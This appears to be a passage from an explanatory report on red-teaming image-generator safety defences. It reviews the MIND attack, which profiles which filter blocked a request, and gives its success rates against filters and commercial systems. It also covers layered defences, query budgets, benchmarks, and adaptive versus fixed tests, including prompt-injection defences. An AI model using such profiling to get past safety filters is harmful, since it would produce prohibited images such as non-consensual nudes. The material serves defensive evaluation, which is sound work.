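The same service can also fail differently on different subjects. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, hostile prompts about sexual content mostly ended in a block, while those about politics mostly ended in a safe image. A profile built from requests about one subject might therefore be misleading about another. A block may also reflect one app's settings instead of the provider's general rules. Google, for example, has a code for pictures in which the filter finds a person or face that the developer's settings don't allow.

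Chance adds more uncertainty because a diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce one picture that the output filter blocks and another that it passes. Suppose two layers are equally likely to act, and each gives its usual response nine times in ten and the other layer's usual response otherwise. One response then provides an average of about 0.53 bits of information about which layer acted, instead of 1 bit. Repeating the request can average out this variation, as it did for Canvel and colleagues, but it also leaves the operator with a longer record of the attempts.

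Repetition helps much less when a poor picture looks like a sanitised one. The nurse might receive a picture of a woman in a T-shirt because a defence removed the bare skin or because the generator failed to follow her instructions. Suppose a defence alters one in ten requests on her subject, always removing the detail she needs, and the generator omits that detail by mistake in one in ten of the remaining pictures. When the detail is missing, the chance that the defence removed it is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%. If a generator is consistently bad at drawing something, its failures will be as regular as those of a defence.

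False alarms cause similar confusion. The developer who asked for rice pudding could have concluded that the service had a strict rule about something in the prompt, when the filter had probably made a mistake. Kaiber warns users that they may receive a moderation message even when nothing appears inappropriate.

A correct inference can also go out of date. OpenAI replaced the classifiers in its first check on prompts between April and September 2026. Someone who had worked out how strict the old classifiers were would have had to start again, and the service might have given no sign of the change. The operator can look up which layer stopped a request if the system logs it, but an outsider has to infer this from the responses.

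## What did the 2026 study of defence profiling find?

In July 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at 360 AI Security Lab and Beihang University published the most direct evidence on whether profiling helps an attacker. Their attack, MIND, keeps an estimate of which defence is active and uses it to guide later attempts. MIND has only black-box access, so it bases this estimate on the kinds of failure described in the previous section.

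The researchers used 95 requests for sexual images and 100 for violent ones, taken from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. In most experiments they attached a defence to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a downloadable generator from 2022, and attacked the combination as though it were a hosted service. They therefore knew which defence MIND was attacking, whereas nobody outside the company knows which defences a commercial system uses. Each of the 95 sexual requests accounts for slightly more than one percentage point, so reporting the results to two decimal places overstates their precision.

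The team tested two versions of MIND, called version A and version B below, which use different language models to write the requests.

### Results against known defences

On sexual content, MIND's attack success rate averaged 95.62% over six filters tested one at a time. These filters checked the prompt, the picture or both. Against two of the image filters, MIND succeeded 100% and 98.95% of the time. A trained text classifier blocked somewhat more, limiting version A to 80% and version B to 88.42%. The best rival attack reached 42.11% against the same classifier.

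Model-level defences held up much better. MIND's success rate against them ranged from about 35% to 61%, and version A reached only 36.84% against one form of concept erasure. A likely reason is that a filter doesn't change what the generator can draw, so an attacker needs only one request that gets through. If training has made the generator bad at drawing nudity, identifying the active defence doesn't restore that ability.

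Success rates were lowest against three layers combined, at 24.21% for one version of MIND and 18.95% for the other. The rival attacks fell to nearly zero. The paper's abstract gives the 95.62% average but not the three-layer result, which is probably closer to what an attacker would achieve against most commercial services, since they have several layers. Even so, an attack that gets about one in five prohibited requests past three defences is a serious problem for an operator. The study did not measure over-refusal, meaning how many permitted requests the three layers would also have blocked.

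MIND's lead over other attacks was less consistent for violent content. Against a model-level defence that steers the generator away from prohibited content during generation, version A succeeded on 41 of 100 requests, version B on 61, and SneakyPrompt, an older automated attack, on 58. Version A did worse than SneakyPrompt and version B was only three requests ahead, although the study claims that MIND consistently outperforms its rivals on violence. MIND did better on average over five violence tests, with success rates of 74.6% for version A and 84.8% for version B, compared with 58.8% for the best rival.

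### Results on commercial systems

The researchers also attacked four systems they described as commercial: Alibaba's Wan-2.5, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5. But SDXL is a downloadable model, so its results are weak evidence of how well a company's hosted defences work.

The researchers scored these attacks by two criteria. Under the looser one, an attack succeeded if a program classified the picture as prohibited. The stricter one also required the picture to match the original request closely enough, as measured by a second program.

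| System | Version A, looser | Version A, stricter | Version B, looser | Version B, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 97.89% | 93.68% | 97.89% | 95.79% |
| Wan-2.5 | 77.89% | 69.47% | 91.58% | 81.05% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 73.68% | 64.21% | 86.32% | 72.63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.05% | 50.53% | 70.52% | 57.89% |

On the three hosted systems, the stricter criterion lowers the success rate by 8 to 14 points. The stricter figure is a better guide to how often attackers get what they want, because someone who wants a fake nude of a particular colleague gains little from a nude of somebody else. Operators have reason to care about the looser figure, because a prohibited picture breaks the rules whether or not it matches the request.

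The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies because the study used the same detector on every system, while each company sets its own rules about nudity. For sexual content, the detector looked for exposed body parts, including breasts and buttocks. The illustration the nurse wanted for her leaflet on breast self-examination would have counted as a successful attack, even on a service that allows medical images.

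In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem in research on chatbots. They examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a widely cited study and judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. They also point out that two equally safe systems can appear to differ if the program judging the results makes more mistakes on one system's output than the other's.

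Version B of MIND did almost 14 points better than version A on Wan-2.5 under the looser criterion, though the two versions differed only in the language model that wrote the requests. That gap is nearly as large as the effect the researchers found for profiling.

### What profiling adds

MIND's high success rates could be due to components other than profiling. To separate the effects, the team ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or weakens one component at a time and measures what changes. They used SDXL and the sexual prompts, and averaged the results over three runs.

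| Version of the attack | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.89% | 14.33 |
| Without the profiler | 83.16% | 24.96 |
| Without detailed reading of failures | 84.21% | 23.40 |
| Without memory of earlier successes | 91.58% | 15.40 |

Without the profiler, success fell by almost 15 percentage points, or 14 of the 95 requests. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23 points for the difference. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Using three runs reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it doesn't make the 95 prompts more representative of what attackers ask for.

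Without the profiler, MIND needed 74% more queries, a larger relative change than the fall in its success rate. Part of that increase may reflect the same fall in success, if the average includes failed requests that used every query allowed. But the number of queries also matters in itself on a hosted service, because each one takes time, may cost money and adds to the record that could get an account suspended.

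Without the profiler, the attack still succeeded on 83% of requests on SDXL, so most of its success there did not depend on profiling. It could adapt to each failure as it happened, but it no longer kept a running estimate that combined those failures. The comparison therefore measures how much that estimate adds to an attack that already adapts. It doesn't compare profiling with a person guessing, or with a list of prompts written in advance.

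Replacing the detailed reading of failures with simpler yes-or-no signals weakened the attack almost as much as removing the profiler. The two losses can't be added together, because the profiler relies on that detailed reading. An operator who made every failure look alike might reduce the benefit of both components, but the study didn't test a system designed to do this.

The choice of SDXL also limits the result. Profiling should be most useful when several defences could have caused a failure, but the researchers did not repeat the ablation on their three-layer system or on any of the hosted services. The effect on those systems could be larger because an attacker has more to learn, or smaller because the layers hide one another and make the attacker's estimate more likely to be wrong.

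### Does the profiler identify the right defence?

The researchers tested the profiler's estimates on six known defences, each running alone. After the first round of attempts, they measured *recall*, the share of cases with a given defence in which the profiler identified it correctly. Recall ranged from 82.11% for one of the image filters to 97.89% for a model-level defence trained into the generator. The average for all six was about 92%.

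That is far better than guessing at random, which would be right about 17% of the time with six defences to choose from and about a third of the time with three broad types (input filter, output filter or model-level defence). The paper describes the test as identifying the type of defence, which is the easier task. When only one defence is present, a written refusal or a missing picture can be enough to reveal its type.

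Diagnosing defences is harder on a commercial service, where several layers may be active and their responses may look alike. The study did not measure recall on Wan-2.5, Seedream or Gemini, which would require the companies' logs or at least their help. MIND's success on those services does not establish that its diagnosis was correct, because an attack can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong.

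In another experiment, the team corrupted up to 20% of the signals that the profiler used to work out what had triggered the text classifier. Version B's success rate against that classifier fell from 88.42% to 84.21%, a difference of four requests. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that MIND tolerates errors. It may also mean that the attack doesn't depend very heavily on the details of its profile, at least against a single text filter.

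### Does each extra layer multiply the protection?

Operators often combine defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If the defences fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an idealised example of ten independent defences that each fail one time in ten, so that all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases.

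The three layers in the MIND study were the text classifier, a filter that uses both text and images, and the model-level defence that steers the generator. Multiplying their separate results for version A gives

0.800 × 0.895 × 0.558 ≈ 0.40.

The same calculation for version B gives 39%. Both predictions are well above the observed success rates of 24.21% and 18.95%, so the combination protected better than multiplication would suggest.

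In contrast, the attack succeeded more often than predicted against the text-and-image filter combined with the steering defence. For version A, the prediction is 0.895 × 0.558, or about 50%, but the attack succeeded on 57.89% of requests. That is slightly higher than the 55.79% it achieved against the steering defence alone, although adding a filter can't make a given picture easier to obtain. The difference is two requests out of 95, and an attack that depends on chance can easily vary by that much between runs. Version B's result of 46.32% was close to the predicted 45%.

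With so few requests, the two-layer results are compatible with independence. The three-layer shortfall is harder to attribute to sampling error. For several reasons, though, the multiplication isn't a strict test of independence, so the shortfall doesn't establish that the three layers complement each other unusually well.

One reason is that an attack success rate covers many attempts. Suppose three layers are independent and a single attempt has a 20% chance of getting past each of them. An attacker with 15 attempts would get past any one layer about 96% of the time, and multiplying three such rates gives roughly 90%. But a single attempt has only a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% chance of passing all three layers, so 15 attempts against the combination would succeed about 11% of the time. When layers are independent on every attempt, the attack success rate against the combination can therefore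 be far lower than the product of their separate rates. This example leaves out MIND's learning between attempts, but the same effect could account for much of the three-layer result.

MIND also writes different requests for different defences. A request that gets past the text classifier may not get past the image filter, so the separate tests don't show whether both layers fail on the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions: whether an attacker can achieve the same prohibited goals against each defence separately, whether two defences fail on the same prompt, and how often an attacker beats the assembled system. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to another.

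Their own experiments on safeguards for language models show that the error can also run in the opposite direction from MIND's three-layer result. When they attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of harmful requests beat every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% succeeded, so the separate tests would have made the system look safer than it was.

Some prompts are also harder than others to turn into a prohibited picture, whichever defence is in place. If 30 of the 95 prompts rarely produced one whatever the attack tried, all the defences would appear to succeed and fail together, even if their designs had nothing in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the prompts accounted for 71% of the association between most of the defences they tested.

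A request can also fail because the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, draws the picture badly, which lowers the success rate in each separate test. Multiplying the rates counts this effect once for every layer, although each picture is generated only once. This would make the prediction too low, and might help explain why the success rate against two layers was higher than predicted.

A better test would send identical prompts to each layer separately and then to the combination. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cultural blind spots in image safety, provides figures of this kind. On one generator, the prompt filter passed 92.1% of the control prompts, the image filter passed 91.4%, and 83.6% passed both. If the filters were independent, 84.2% would be expected to pass both. On the other four generators, the share that passed both was one to just over two percentage points above the prediction.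 The filters were close to independent on these prompts, but they were also so weak that most prompts passed both. The prompts were fixed, so the figures don't show what would happen if an attacker searched for weaknesses that the two filters share.

How the layers work may matter as much as how many there are. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions that AI agents propose, again without an adaptive attacker. A rule-based check missed 13.4% of the prohibited actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

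He also found that a check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the others. One improvement reduced the rule-based check's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. The MIND results may show the opposite. The text classifier alone stopped only 12% to 20% of requests, but when the team added it to the other two layers, the success rate fell from around half to less than a quarter.

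### How reliable are the success rates?

An automated detector decided whether each attack had succeeded, so its mistakes affect every result. The researchers rescored some of the pictures with a second detector. The success rate fell from 100% to 84.21% for one image filter and by nearly 15 points for another, but rose by about 6 points for the text classifier. For the model-level defences, the two detectors' results differed by only two or three points. These defences were much harder to beat than the filters under both detectors, and that finding is more dependable than the near-perfect scores against individual filters.

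Making the original detector stricter also lowered the attack's success rate on SDXL from 97.89% to 78.95%, a larger drop than removing the profiler caused. The ablation is still a valid comparison, because all four versions of the attack in it faced the same detector settings. But the profiler's advantage may not hold under the stricter setting, since some of the 14 extra successes may have been borderline pictures.

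The researchers counted an attack as successful as soon as the detector flagged a picture, so even a detector that is rarely wrong about a single picture could make a failed attack look successful after repeated attempts. For example, if a hypothetical detector wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a hundred, and its mistakes were independent, an attack that produced 14 harmless pictures would have a 13% chance of appearing to succeed. For violence, the researchers raised the detector's threshold because the usual setting produced too many false positives.

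Two people also checked a random sample of 100 results. They agreed well with each other (a kappa above 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the paper reports high agreement between them and the automated judgments. Most of the successes are therefore unlikely to have been mistakes. But the sample was spread over many defences and systems, so it is too small to show how many successes were false for any one of them.

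The study compares MIND with six other attacks but not with simply sending the same request again. Chouldechova and colleagues show why that comparison matters. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful prompts to a chatbot 50 times each, with its answers set to vary widely, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 specialised attacks scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

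Repetition would probably also help against an image generator, since the same prompt can produce different pictures, but not against an input filter that always gives the same result for a given prompt. A test with the same number of attempts would show how much of MIND's success comes from repeated attempts. The ablation partly shows this, since the version without the profiler made more attempts on average and still did worse.

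### Do attackers need to profile a service?

Simple methods can work too. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (April 2026), Mustafa, Ye and colleagues reported success rates of 49% to 74% on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen using ordinary written requests, without any automated search. Their prompts and scoring differ from MIND's, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures how much better profiling is. The results do suggest that many attackers could get prohibited pictures without profiling, as users reportedly did with Grok in January.

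Profiling therefore matters most once a service already blocks the easy requests. On SDXL, it raised MIND's score by about 15 points and reduced the attempts needed per request by more than ten, which would help someone who needs a particular picture or expects the provider to close their account. But if plain requests still succeed half the time, an operator will probably prevent more harm by strengthening the filters than by hiding which filter acted.

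## How does testing against an adapting attacker differ from using fixed prompts?

To check whether plain requests for prohibited pictures still succeed, an operator can write a list of such requests, send each one and count the prohibited pictures that come back. The list is a *fixed test set* if the tester writes it beforehand and doesn't change it in response to the system's answers. Many of the safety figures that companies and researchers publish come from fixed sets. These figures describe how a service handled those particular requests, but an attacker can send different ones and choose them after seeing what failed.

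### Three kinds of test

Suppose an operator tests how well its service blocks fake nudes, using photographs of consenting adults because the law limits what else testers may do. One tester sends 200 written requests, once each. A second keeps revising each request until a prohibited picture appears or the attempts run out, learning only whether each attempt succeeded. A third has the same number of attempts as the second, but also uses the failures to estimate which defence is active and choose the next attempt.

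| Test | What the tester carries over from earlier attempts | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Nothing | How often this version fails on these prompts |
| Repeated attempts | Pass or fail | How long the defences hold against persistence |
| Attempts informed by a profile | An estimate of which defences are active and how strict they are | How well the defences hold against someone who studies them |

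Repeated attempts range from resending the same words, which involves no adaptation, to an automated search that uses each pass or fail to choose its next request, which is already an adaptive attack. To find out what a profile adds, a researcher therefore has to compare a profiling attack with repeated attempts under the same *query budget*, the number of attempts allowed for each prohibited request.

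### When a fixed set works better

A fixed set of prompts is better for comparing two versions of a system. Both versions receive the same prompts, so an unusually hard prompt affects both equally. An adaptive attack generates different requests for each version, so one may do worse by chance.

*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) takes this control further. It describes a defence that can use more or less computation on each image, and its experiments on the defence's settings keep both the prompts and the random seeds fixed. A seed determines the noise from which a diffusion model starts, so a change in the result comes from the setting rather than from different starting noise. The paper also reports tests on four additional prompt sets. More computation generally lowered the attack success rate on all four, but by varying amounts,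 so a single set would have given a poor estimate of the benefit.

Fixed prompt sets are also practical to run after every update, and they can show which category of content the system now handles worse. They are particularly suited to measuring over-refusal. A nurse who wants an illustration for a leaflet isn't trying to get around the filter, so a fixed list of ordinary medical requests represents her fairly.

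### How two public benchmarks were built

The usefulness of a fixed prompt set depends on what is in it. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues first checked I2P, the public collection that also supplied sexual prompts for the MIND study. Human annotators judged 36.3% of its 4,703 prompts to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. They labelled another 35.1% as copyright, a category absent from the original labels, and only 2.6% as sexual content, compared with 17.7% originally.

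Part of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. A collection of prompts that tend to produce nudity can include some that a person would not read as sexual. A filter that passes such a prompt has not necessarily made a mistake, and a test that counts it as an error will understate the filter's accuracy.

Jin and colleagues therefore assembled a new set from I2P, online forums and other collections, with people checking the labels. It has 3,750 prohibited prompts, 2,000 prompts from an earlier attack and 10,000 permitted prompts written by real users. Because it includes permitted prompts, it measures over-refusal as well as missed violations. Some of the results for input filters were:

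| Input filter | Prohibited prompts flagged | Permitted prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, given examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o caught the most prohibited prompts, but it also flagged more than half of the permitted ones, which would make it unusable as an input filter in that form. It did far better on finished images, catching 86.4% of the prohibited ones and wrongly flagging 2.9% of the permitted ones. OpenAI's moderation filter scored low partly because the benchmark defines prohibited content broadly. The filter flagged 69.7% of the sexual prompts but only 5.1% of the copyright prompts. These are also older models, so the table is better evidence of the trade-off than of what current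 services achieve.

The benchmark then ran five published attacks on 400 prohibited requests, against seven generators with one filter on the prompt and another on the picture. Two of the attacks got past both filters about half the time or more, up to 58.5%. But when people checked the pictures, no attack succeeded on more than 8.25% of requests for any generator, because most of the requests that got through produced something harmless. Counting every unblocked request as a success would have made the success rate look several times too high.

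The second benchmark is *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. They collected 12,251 prompts, had a language model rewrite them for clarity, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the rest into 14 categories. They then ran the prompts on two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped those that did not produce the intended content. People wrote down what made each picture a violation, which gives an automated judge something specific to look for. The final set has 6,432 prompts, and the judge's accuracy was about 91.8%.

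On eight downloadable generators without added filters, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the prompts produced a prohibited picture, averaged over the categories. The test makes two pictures per prompt and counts a success if either is prohibited. If each picture had an independent 50% chance of being prohibited, the success rate would be 75%, so these figures aren't comparable with those from a test that makes one picture per prompt.

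Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators tend to be riskier. That is plausible, since better generators follow instructions more faithfully, but their choice of prompts could exaggerate the effect because Stable Diffusion 3, which scored highest, was one of the two generators they used to select them. The results by category are more informative. PixArt, another of the generators, produced prohibited pictures for 20.8% of the explicitly pornographic prompts but 92.8% of those about weapons and conflict, so a test limited to nudity would have made it look much safer than it was.

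The results for filters show how a fixed set of prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a keyword list cut the average rate from 79.0% to 11.9%, compared with 17.0% for a trained text classifier and 66.2% and 51.0% for two image filters. But the researchers had written the list to cover the benchmark's own categories, and the rewriting stage had made the prompts more explicit, which helps any filter that looks for particular words. (The word list in the table above caught fewer than one in six prohibited prompts.) The comparison also left out permitted prompts, so it doesn't measure how many of them the list would have blocked.

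One of the attacks that change the prompt's wording achieved high success rates against the keyword list in several categories. It did worse than any other attack against the trained text classifier, where attacks of a different type did well. The ranking of the defences therefore depended on the attack, and an attacker who knew which filter was active could have chosen an attack suited to it.

### What OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 show

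OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited pictures. It compared the release's two models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The figures below are the share of prompts that produced a prohibited picture that the defences would have let the user see.

| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
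| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

For sexual content, the share of prohibited pictures shown fell by three-quarters with Sunburst and by half with Flare. Neither change was statistically significant, nor was any other change in how often prohibited pictures were shown. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual content fit one, two and four failures among 193 prompts. If that is right, there were only three fewer failures with Sunburst and two fewer with Flare.

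OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits a fixed set because it compares the two versions prompt by prompt. The test counts only the prompts on which their outcomes differed. If neither version is safer, each of those prompts is equally likely to favour either one. If Sunburst's one failure was also a failure for Images 2.0, three prompts would differ, all in Sunburst's favour. The chance of a result at least that lopsided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

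The older version failed only four times, so no result could have shown a significant improvement. Even if Sunburst had never failed, the p-value would have been 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that the versions are equally safe, and the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% is weak evidence that they differ. Determining whether they differ would require a larger set of prompts or harder ones. The zero for extremism is also weak evidence of safety, because the percentages in that category fit a set of only 39 prompts. A system that failed on 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of getting through all 39 without a failure.

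The test detected a change in how the system handles hostile prompts. Across all categories, the share that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and the share that was blocked fell. Both changes were statistically significant, although OpenAI did not adjust for its large number of comparisons.

OpenAI cautions that its findings apply only to a fixed adversarial test set and to the versions it tested. "Adversarial" here means the company wrote the prompts to be difficult. It did not revise them when the system blocked them, so the results don't show how Images 2.5 would perform against someone who kept changing their prompts to get past the blocks.

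### Why the query budget matters

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Small differences between defences become large ones as the budget grows:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
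| 5% | 40.1% | 72.3% | 99.4% |

Researchers sometimes compare attacks without allowing for the number of attempts each one gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of a chatbot in which a new attack appeared to succeed 89% of the time and an established one 31%. The two rates measure different things, because the new attack could use the best of 392 answers to each request, while the researchers judged the established one on a single answer. A request with only a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed about 98% of the time in 392 independent tries.

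Real attempts are rarely independent, though, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. Resending a prompt doesn't help against a consistent input filter. An attacker who learns from failures may do better with each attempt, but an operator can cut the attempts short by suspending the account.

Prompts also differ in difficulty. Suppose that one prompt in fifty has a 50% chance of success on each attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but the success rate after 25 attempts is about 2%, instead of the 22% it would be if every prompt had a 1% chance. For a given average, differences between prompts always lower the success rate from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they made a chatbot's answers more random. The average success of a single attempt stayed near 20% over most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose because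 more prompts had a small chance of success on each attempt.

Treating repeated attempts as independent can greatly overestimate how often an attack succeeds. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested an attack that gets image generators to draw harmful text. On a model called Qwen-Image, the attack succeeded on 59% of requests at the first attempt, without feedback. Up to two further rounds, guided by feedback on what had gone wrong, raised this to 71%, and more rounds added little. Three independent attempts at 59% each would have reached 93%. Only about 12 of every 41 requests that failed at first succeeded in the next two rounds, so those requests must have been much harder than average.

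The same reasoning limits what can be concluded about Images 2.5. If Sunburst's true average for sexual prompts were 0.52%, sending each prompt 25 times could succeed at least once on anywhere from 0.5% of the prompts, if one always works and the others never do, to about 12%, if all are equally hard. A single pass through a fixed set can't narrow this range. An attacker who changed the prompts could do better than either figure.

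No single budget suits every test. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), an automated attack on image generators kept improving until about 250 rounds, whereas the attack on Qwen-Image levelled off after two. The right budget also depends on the defence. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested an attack on four language models with budgets of 10 to 100 attempts per request. On two of the models, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 made little difference. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the gains came between 10 and 50 attempts, so stopping at 10 would have made them look much safer than a longer test did.

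### What happened when tests of language models adapted

The clearest evidence that fixed tests can overstate security comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks, tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

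Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For a third defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences that let through almost no attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. One reason is that developers use known attacks to build a defence, then test it on similar ones.

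The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people could attempt each case. However, a popular image service also faces many people.

Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. Against the filters, they also gave the automated attack the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do in twenty attempts, but they are good evidence that the original tests had not justified confidence in the defences.

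In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested existing defences on two language models. They recorded the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On one model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

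These figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40. They chose those 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had beaten the undefended model, which probably made the adaptive rate higher than it would have been on all 420. Taking the best of several attacks also tends to raise the rate, especially with so few cases, since each one changes it by 2.5 points. Adaptation probably increased success, as it had in the earlier study, but the 20-point gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

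Neither study involved image generators. An image filter is a trained classifier with the same basic weakness, so a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests is likely. However, an attacker on an image service also has to get the generator to draw the prohibited content. In the test by Jin and colleagues, most requests that passed the filters failed at this step. The gap could therefore be smaller for images, especially where the developer has changed the generator itself.

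### Has anyone compared the three tests on equal terms?

No published study appears to run a fixed set of prompts, plain repetition, pass-or-fail attempts and a profiling attack against the same image system with the same query budget. The MIND ablation by Yang and colleagues comes closest.

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* compares its attack with a version that gets no feedback. The attack did worse than that version when its memory of its best earlier prompts was removed but the other feedback was kept. So an attack that adapts can do worse than one that doesn't if the information it relies on is incomplete. The same could happen to an attacker with a wrong profile of a service's defences.

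*Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a fairer comparison for models that read images instead of producing them. It ran rival attacks repeatedly on the same requests until they had used roughly as many queries in total as the new adaptive attack, which still outperformed them. A study of image generators could copy this design and add the missing versions. It should use a system with several layers and report success after each attempt as well as at the end.

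### What should a test report?

A credible report includes what the attacker knew, because this can change the result considerably even when the defence stays the same. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on a hidden check. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked. For an image service, the report should specify whether the tester saw only what a user sees or also had error codes, filter scores or the company's internal instructions. Testing at more than one level of knowledge would show how much the defence depends on secrecy.

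A success rate should be reported with its query budget, as in "30% within 25 attempts", because "30%" alone could describe one attempt or a thousand. The count should include attempts spent learning about the defence. If the attack reuses what it learns from one request on the next, the report should give the total for the whole test. Too small a budget can also make a fix look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that extra training seemed to protect a search model much better against a weak attack than against one with more computation, and warns of "a false sense of robustness".

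The report must define success and show that the judge can recognise it. If a judge correctly identifies a share *T* of the prohibited pictures and wrongly flags a share *F* of the harmless ones, then a system with a true success rate *a* will on average have a measured rate of

*Ta* + *F*(1 − *a*).

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of prohibited pictures but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the apparent successes will be false alarms. These false alarms matter more when the system is safer. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately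 for each system and each attack.

People have to check enough pictures to estimate the error rate in every comparison. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, three trained annotators assessed 3,520 pairs of prompts and images, which was enough because it included 220 for each attack on each generator. Their assessments confirmed that the new attack was the most successful on all four generators.

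A report should separate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts, which a confidence interval can describe, from the variation between runs, which the tester can measure only by repeating the attack. Both matter most in small categories. Even if an attack fails every time, that is limited evidence that the system is safe, because someone else may think of a better attack. But a single verified success proves that a weakness exists, and an operator can act on it without knowing how often the attack works.

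Finally, the report should give the over-refusal rate for the same version and settings that the attacker faced. Otherwise an operator could improve its score by lowering every threshold until the attack failed. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 doesn't report how many permitted requests the system blocked, so readers can't rule out that part of the improvement came from blocking more of them. A fixed list of permitted requests is enough to check for over-refusal, if it includes hard cases like the nurse's as well as easy ones like landscapes and birthday cards.

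## Which defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything that profiling could reveal, as well as the defence's inner workings. If a defence survives a strong white-box attack, the operator doesn't have to rely on secrecy.

Of five defences published in 2025 and 2026, one checks the prompt, one rewrites it, and three change the generator or what reaches it. At least three of the five teams attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked.

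### Checking the prompt

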